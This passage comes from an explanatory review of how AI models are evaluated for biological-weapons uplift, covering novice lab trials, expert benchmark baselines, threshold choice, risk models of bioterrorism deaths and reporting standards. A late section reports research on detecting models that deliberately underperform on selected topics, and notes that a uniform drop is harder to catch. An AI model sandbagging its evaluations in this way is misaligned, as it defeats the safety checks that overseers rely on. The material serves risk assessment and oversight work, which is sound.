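On some tasks, the models made no difference. Novices scored zero on the ABC-Bench task of evading DNA order screening, both with and without models. On a long virology design task, novices averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues think the models didn't help there because they had given everyone the paper describing the method, so nobody needed to search for it. They had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version, which makes its scores hard to compare with those of models working alone. That mistake affected both human groups, so it doesn't explain why their scores were so close.

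### How both results can hold

The two headline figures, 1.42 and 4.16, exaggerate the disagreement because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. On the cell-growing task, the ratio of success rates was 1.25, but the odds ratio was (53/24) / (42/34) = 1.8. Ratios of success rates also have less room to grow when the starting rate is high. If 55% of people succeed without models, a perfect assistant could raise the rate by a factor of at most 1.8, compared with 20 if only 5% do.

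The starting points differed partly because of how researchers had chosen the tasks. SecureBio had removed virology test questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so the internet group was bound to struggle. By contrast, people have published many guides and videos on growing cells, so a model used in a laboratory has to add something to them. The long virology task fits this explanation, because the models' advantage disappeared once everyone had the right paper.

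This explains less about producing virus or measuring RNA, where few people succeeded with the internet alone, leaving plenty of room for improvement. For these tasks, the difference between answering a question and running an experiment probably matters more. The expert who writes a test question has already picked out the relevant facts and described them in technical terms. A novice at the bench must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason benchmark scores may overstate how much models help novices.

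Another possible reason is that people used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells could have helped a model identify the problem. But neither people who used the models more nor those who uploaded more images were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Training people to use the models better might have helped, but encouraging them to use the models more might not have.

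The models themselves caused some of the failures. In the cloning task, they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models placed their first order for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to order the right ones. Claude Opus 4, which was available to them, had matched or beaten the human score on LAB-Bench's cloning questions in Anthropic's tests. Expert-level accuracy on those questions evidently did not ensure useful help with a real cloning project, even though much of the difficulty was in planning, which people do on a screen.

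*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That is a fair reading, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and time limits. A direct test would be to give the same novices both the questions and the corresponding laboratory work, and check whether those who gained most on the questions also gained most in the laboratory.

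### Skill that people learn only by doing

Sceptics of the danger from language models explain weak laboratory results by arguing that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. The most important kind for this argument is somatic knowledge, the physical skill people learn by practice, such as handling cells without contaminating them. A chatbot can describe the movements, but the user still has to practise them. If this skill is the main obstacle, a model could outscore every expert on a written test and still be little help to an attacker.

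Ho and Berg think this argument has some force but may overstate the importance of physical skill. They observe that expert virologists don't seem to treat it as a much bigger obstacle than others. They also point out that much tacit knowledge isn't physical. One example is knowing which of several plausible causes usually explains a failed experiment, and a test such as VCT can measure some of this knowledge. Anyone who believes that tacit knowledge in general protects against misuse should therefore be more worried when models do well on such tests. Ho and Berg still accept that only physical trials could fully answer the objection.

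They wrote in June 2025, before anyone had results from the Boston laboratory, and those results partly support their reply. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group grew cells without a mentor. The models helped most clearly with this hands-on task and gave no visible advantage in cloning, where participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if physical skill had been the main limit on what models could add.

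But the trial also supports the sceptics on one point. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video can apparently teach some of the physical skill that text can't, which makes that skill less of a barrier, but this help comes from the internet rather than from a language model. Participants also had weeks of practice and unlimited attempts, which is how people acquire somatic knowledge. An attacker without a laboratory couldn't practise this way.

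Access to a laboratory is a separate objection, which this trial could not test because the researchers provided the building, equipment and materials. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say that suitable facilities are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but add that many people already have access to one. They also warn that laboratory trials could make models look more dangerous than they are by supplying the infrastructure or choosing easy tasks, while a short trial with ordinary volunteers could miss what a determined group might achieve over a longer period. Hong and colleagues' trial has both kinds of weakness, because participants didn't have to combine the stages into one continuous project and had only eight weeks.

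### What is known about newer models

The Boston trial tested the models of mid-2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, so it had little chance to affect the outcome. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore doesn't apply to 2026 models. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with sequences might have helped participants through cloning, the task on which they gained least, but it might not help a novice who fails to notice a problem or describes it badly. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve.

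*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study that compared a pre-release frontier model with internet access. Its researchers invited more than 7,000 people, screened them for relevant coursework and experience with language models, and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-specialists. The teams were in three experimental groups and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If the teams were spread evenly, each group had about 44 per type of threat, fewer than the 76 or 77 people per group in the Boston trial. Whether 44 teams are enough depends on how often teams succeed, as we saw from the nine completions in Boston.

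Reflection AI ran a small trial, with no laboratory work, before releasing its open model Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a rival open model. Graders checked their plans for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need.

Because the sample was small and one result was an extreme outlier, Reflection AI concluded only that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial's design does not support even that conclusion. Comparing two models can show that one helps more than the other, but both could be very helpful and still produce similar plans. Measuring uplift would have required a group with ordinary resources and no model. A small, noisy trial is also weak evidence that an effect is absent. The company has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

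## How the choice of threshold changed the conclusions

Trials with novices are rare, so developers still judge most models by benchmark scores. The expert scores they use for comparison come from different kinds of specialists, who took the tests under different conditions.

| Test | Expert score (%) | Experts | Conditions | Statistic | Response when models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology and chemistry | 60.5 and 43.3 | Two for each subject | No outside resources | Average | Shanghai AI Lab warned that the knowledge may be widely accessible |
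| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 79 | PhD-level scientists | Any tools except AI chat | Average | OpenAI rewrote the test without answer options |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42 or 54 | 19 PhD scientists | No answer options | Median or 80th percentile | GPT-6 Astra did not reach 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 12 PhD scientists | Unpublished protocols | 80th percentile | OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High risk, as a precaution |
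| BioLP-Bench | 38.4 | Graduate students | No answer options | Average | Shanghai AI Lab noted a possible threshold crossing; xAI added filters |
| VCT | 22.1 | Virologists | Own specialities, with internet | Average | Anthropic tightened safeguards for Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4; xAI added filters; Reflection AI rated its model's risk "Limited" |
| ABC-Bench | 20 to 33 | 9 to 13 biologists per task | Five hours, internet, had to write code | Average and median | SecureBio's team published the comparison |

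Several of these scores come from very few people, and evaluators took many of them from other researchers' papers. Shanghai AI Lab, xAI and Anthropic all did this, so they compared their models with people they had not tested. Some models worked without tools on questions that experts had answered with a browser, and Grok 4 answered only text questions, while the virologists also answered questions with images.

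These mismatches can bias conclusions in opposite directions. The WMDP experts' reliance on memory probably makes models look more dangerous than they are, while the ProtocolQA experts' access to the original protocols may make models look safer. Evaluators therefore can't correct the expert thresholds by raising or lowering them all.

The choice of threshold strongly affected the verdicts. Averaging two tests kept o4-mini on the safe side of Shanghai AI Lab's troubleshooting threshold. OpenAI could place GPT-6 Astra clearly below the ProtocolQA threshold because it used the 80th-percentile scientist's score instead of the median.

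The threshold had less effect on safeguards. Anthropic distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 on other evidence, xAI filtered chemistry requests without citing an expert score, and OpenAI was already treating some models as High before it tested Astra. All three might well have made the same decisions without expert scores.

### A lower threshold for ruling danger out

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. METR proposes treating such a model as safe from catastrophic misuse if it is less capable overall than the leading models of early 2024, scores substantially lower than human experts and those leading models on a few cheap tests, and has had no special training on biological or chemical data.

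For biology, the template suggests ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. METR leaves the thresholds blank for each developer to fill in, but wants them "significantly below human expert performance". It lists some scores for reference:

| | Experts (%) | OpenAI's o1 models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 79 | 73.1 (o1-preview) | 57.4 |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4 | 33 (o1) | 20 |

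A model that reaches any of the thresholds needs more intensive tests, such as giving non-experts safe laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The developer must also add whatever safeguards the results show are needed, or halt development until it can.

A low threshold suits this purpose because running unnecessary tests on a harmless model is much less serious than failing to investigate a dangerous one further. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to allow for errors in the expert score, better prompting and tools, and the possibility that a model can help novices before it matches experts.

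For example, a developer could start with the experts' score of 79% on ProtocolQA, subtract eight points for sampling error and subtract another ten for weak elicitation. The ten points are a guess, but the resulting threshold would be 61%. The five models closest to Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line for troubleshooting scored between 63.9% and 76.9% on ProtocolQA, so all of them would need further testing under this threshold, while none would under a threshold of 79%.

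In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) instead describe performance below expert level as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. That threshold would miss a model that helps novices before it matches experts, so METR's margin seems safer.

A threshold can also be based on novices' scores. In an invented example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues describe a developer that treats a score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because science undergraduates score 60% on the same multiple-choice test. The developer treats a higher score as only minor evidence of danger and runs more tests. Comparing a model with novices addresses uplift more directly than comparing it with experts, since a model that knows less than its users has less to teach them. But a model can have the same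 average score as undergraduates and still know answers that they don't.

METR also wants developers to publish two scores for each dangerous capability. The first works like Anthropic's rule-out thresholds, and the second is the developer's best estimate of how a model that has the capability would score. METR allows developers to use expert performance for the first score on private tests that are still in development, so it doesn't reject expert baselines altogether.

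Such low thresholds are of little use to the leading developers, whose models passed them long ago. These developers need another way to decide how worrying a high score is.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much harm a given increase in capability would cause. It considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti supposes that AI has passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judged the attack plans that people made with its help to be satisfactory.

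Righetti then estimates six quantities, with and without the AI:

1. how many people there are in three groups: PhD biologists with laboratory skills, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else with the necessary resources
2. what share of each group could synthesise such a virus
3. how often the authorities or other obstacles would stop them
4. what share would try in a given year
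5. how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill

The first three give the number of people capable of an attack. The fourth and fifth turn that number into an annual probability of an epidemic, and the sixth turns the probability into expected deaths.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
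| Annual probability of an epidemic (%) | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| 90% range for that probability (%) | 0.02–1.40 | 0.15–12.75 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not PhD biologists, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to attempt an attack. He puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at about 20% and the resulting deaths at about 2.5 million. Multiplying these central values does not give exactly the totals in the table, because Righetti's simulations vary the quantities within ranges.

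Righetti's main estimate is 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

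All these figures are very uncertain. The upper end of the range for the probability with AI is 85 times the lower end, and the share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate because there have been so few attacks. The estimates also assume that nobody adds further safeguards, and they leave out state weapons programmes and attacks with agents such as anthrax.

This model requires a trial result rather than a benchmark score, and no formula converts 60% on VCT into a ten-point rise in the number of people who can make a virus. Even the Boston laboratory trial doesn't settle whether the AI models of mid-2025 had this effect, because its confidence interval didn't rule out a gain of roughly ten points on its separate, harmless tasks.

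Righetti's method is still more useful than expert parity for setting thresholds, because it includes assumptions about harm that a critic can change, and an expert score does not. For example, someone who thinks he has overestimated the number of would-be attackers can lower that figure and see how much the result falls.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

An estimate of harm makes it possible to work out where a threshold should be. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards, H the harm they would avert if the model is dangerous, and P the probability that a model with a given score is dangerous. Safeguards are worth adding if

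P × H > C, or P > C / H

If safeguards cost $1 billion a year, a figure used only for illustration, and would prevent half of the additional $100 billion in harm that Righetti estimates, a developer should add them once the probability of danger exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

To turn this probability into a test score, an evaluator has to estimate how the probability of danger rises with the score. The following invented figures are for a test on which experts score 79%.

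| Model's score (%) | Probability of danger (%) | Expected harm averted | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 70 | 2 | 1.0 | Break-even |
| 79 (experts) | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 90 | 12 | 6.0 | Yes |

With these figures, the threshold should be 70%. A developer who added safeguards only at expert parity would release models scoring in the seventies without them, even though the safeguards would be worth their cost. If the safeguards cost 4 instead of 1, they would be worth adding only above a probability of 8%, and expert parity would be too low a threshold. The right threshold depends on the test, the harm and the cost of acting, and it may not match the experts' score.

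The rule also explains why different responses need different thresholds. If further testing costs only 0.1, it is worth doing once the probability of danger reaches about 0.2%, provided the tests would catch a dangerous model. So METR can reasonably ask for more tests at a score that would not justify expensive safeguards.

Some tests can't change the decision about whether to add safeguards, whatever threshold is used. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model is dangerous, and a low score would reduce it to 3%. If safeguards are worth adding above 2%, the developer should add them whatever the score. The test may still help the developer choose which safeguards to add.

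H is the harm that the safeguards would avert, not all the harm a model could do. If attackers can easily switch to an equally capable open model, one developer's safeguards avert less harm and are harder to justify. Reflection AI made a similar argument when it cited comparable open models to support its "Limited" rating for Beam. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, nobody adds safeguards.

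### Comparing models that have passed the experts

Once most models outscore the experts, evaluators also need a way to tell the models apart. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) called for tests "beyond human expert performance" and said they would require new tools. The problem extends beyond biology. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) and found nearly half were saturated. Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate, but keeping the questions private made no clear difference.

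RAND's August 2026 study does this with item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets c to 1/k for a question with k options and to 0 for an open-ended question.

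A computer program estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties by finding the values that make all the models' answers most probable. A question that only the strongest models get right gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that answers such questions correctly gets a high ability estimate.

Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and both answer four-option questions with a discrimination of 1.5. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, they would be right 96% and 99% of the time. On a hard question with a difficulty of 2.5, they would be right 49% and 76% of the time. A benchmark full of easy questions would therefore make the models look almost equal.

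Ellison and colleagues used the method, together with a classification of what the tasks mean, to ask what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. An evaluator can use the difficult tasks that still separate models to describe which kinds of problem a new model solves that its predecessors didn't. This is more informative than reporting that the new model and its predecessors all outscored the experts. However, the link between these tasks and real attacks is still theoretical.

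Most of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions may add little information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares how evenly the questions in several benchmarks contribute to separating models. WMDP's biology set was the most uneven, with a few questions accounting for most of the separation. A model's lead over the two experts on the whole set may therefore come largely from questions that do little to distinguish models.

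The method could also make expert baselines cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions about safe behaviour and found that three tests of 25 carefully chosen questions each gave nearly the same estimates as the full set. If this worked for biology, an evaluator could give 25 questions to dozens of experts instead of 1,273 questions to two. The evaluator would first have to check that questions that distinguish between models also distinguish between people, because a fact that is easy for a model to recall may be hard for a biologist.

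Item response theory can also help check low scores, which matters for rule-out thresholds. A model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly may be underperforming on purpose. Rivera and colleagues detected 90% of the runs in which they had told a model to do badly on selected topics, and wrongly flagged 10% of normal runs. The method worked less well when a model did worse on everything, because it looked like an ordinary weaker model. Detecting this uniform drop required a record of the model's earlier ability.

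None of this provides a new threshold for concern, so an evaluator still needs a trial or a risk estimate to decide which ability is dangerous. An ability of 3 is a position on a scale built from the models in the study, and Rivera and colleagues caution that future models will need their own calibration. A single ability can also hide differences between skills. In their data, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the results of the two kinds of test partly cancelled out when averaged. Shanghai AI Lab's averages of knowledge and refusals have a similar weakness.

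### What reports should disclose about human scores

Ho and Berg found many companies' biology evaluations too opaque to tell what they measured. They accept that companies may be withholding hazardous details, but doubt that this explains all of the secrecy. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

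Several of the 28 criteria in the STREAM reporting standard would have made the expert scores in this field easier to interpret. Under these criteria, a developer should publish a margin of error for the human score, explain why it chose an average or another statistic, and report how long the experts spent on a typical question and how it motivated them. If experts had too little time or reason to try, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. All this information should be in the developer's own report, even if the human score comes from someone else's paper. xAI's phrase "human expert performance" for BioLP-Bench gives far less information than this.

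The standard also says developers should state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, whether they chose those scores before running the test, and what results would have changed their overall conclusion. If they use no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a panel of eight biosecurity specialists who agree on what scores would concern them. They also accept that a human comparison may be uninformative once weaker models have far outscored the experts, as has happened with WMDP.

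STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer can satisfy it with a poor baseline. A report that fully described a baseline of two experts working from memory could get full marks for disclosure, and readers would know how little weight to give the experts' score.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. No report included an example question from its biology or chemistry benchmarks, a full account of elicitation, or a description of specific results that would have overturned its conclusions. The sample is small and the grading involved judgement, although Reed and colleagues invited the companies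 to dispute their grades.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven, as they acknowledge, because Gemini had to pick one right answer while the virologists had taken the harder multiple-response version.

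The same difference in format affected OpenAI's results. On the single-answer version of VCT, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested them on the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An evaluator who compared o3's 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would have overstated o3's lead by 15 points and missed its improvement over o1.

McCaslin and colleagues take much of their advice on collecting human scores from a 2025 position paper on rigorous human baselines by Wei and colleagues. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Wei's team warns that small samples have often produced unreliable baselines in machine learning. The team recommends calculating the required sample size in advance, adapting tests designed for models so that people can take them properly, and giving participants suitable time and incentives. It also cautions that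 shortening a test to save money can make human and model scores less comparable.

The required number of experts depends on how much they differ and how small a gap the evaluator wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation between experts' scores and d is the gap between the average expert and the model, an 80% chance of detecting the gap takes roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

experts, treating the model's score as exact. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a ten-point gap takes about 31 experts, more than OpenAI had for open-ended ProtocolQA. A larger gap needs far fewer. On ABC-Bench's fragment task, the experts' scores had a standard deviation of about 40 points, but even the weakest model was 37 points above their average. About nine experts would be enough to detect a gap of that size, and the study had 12. Detecting a ten-point gap on the same task would take about 125.
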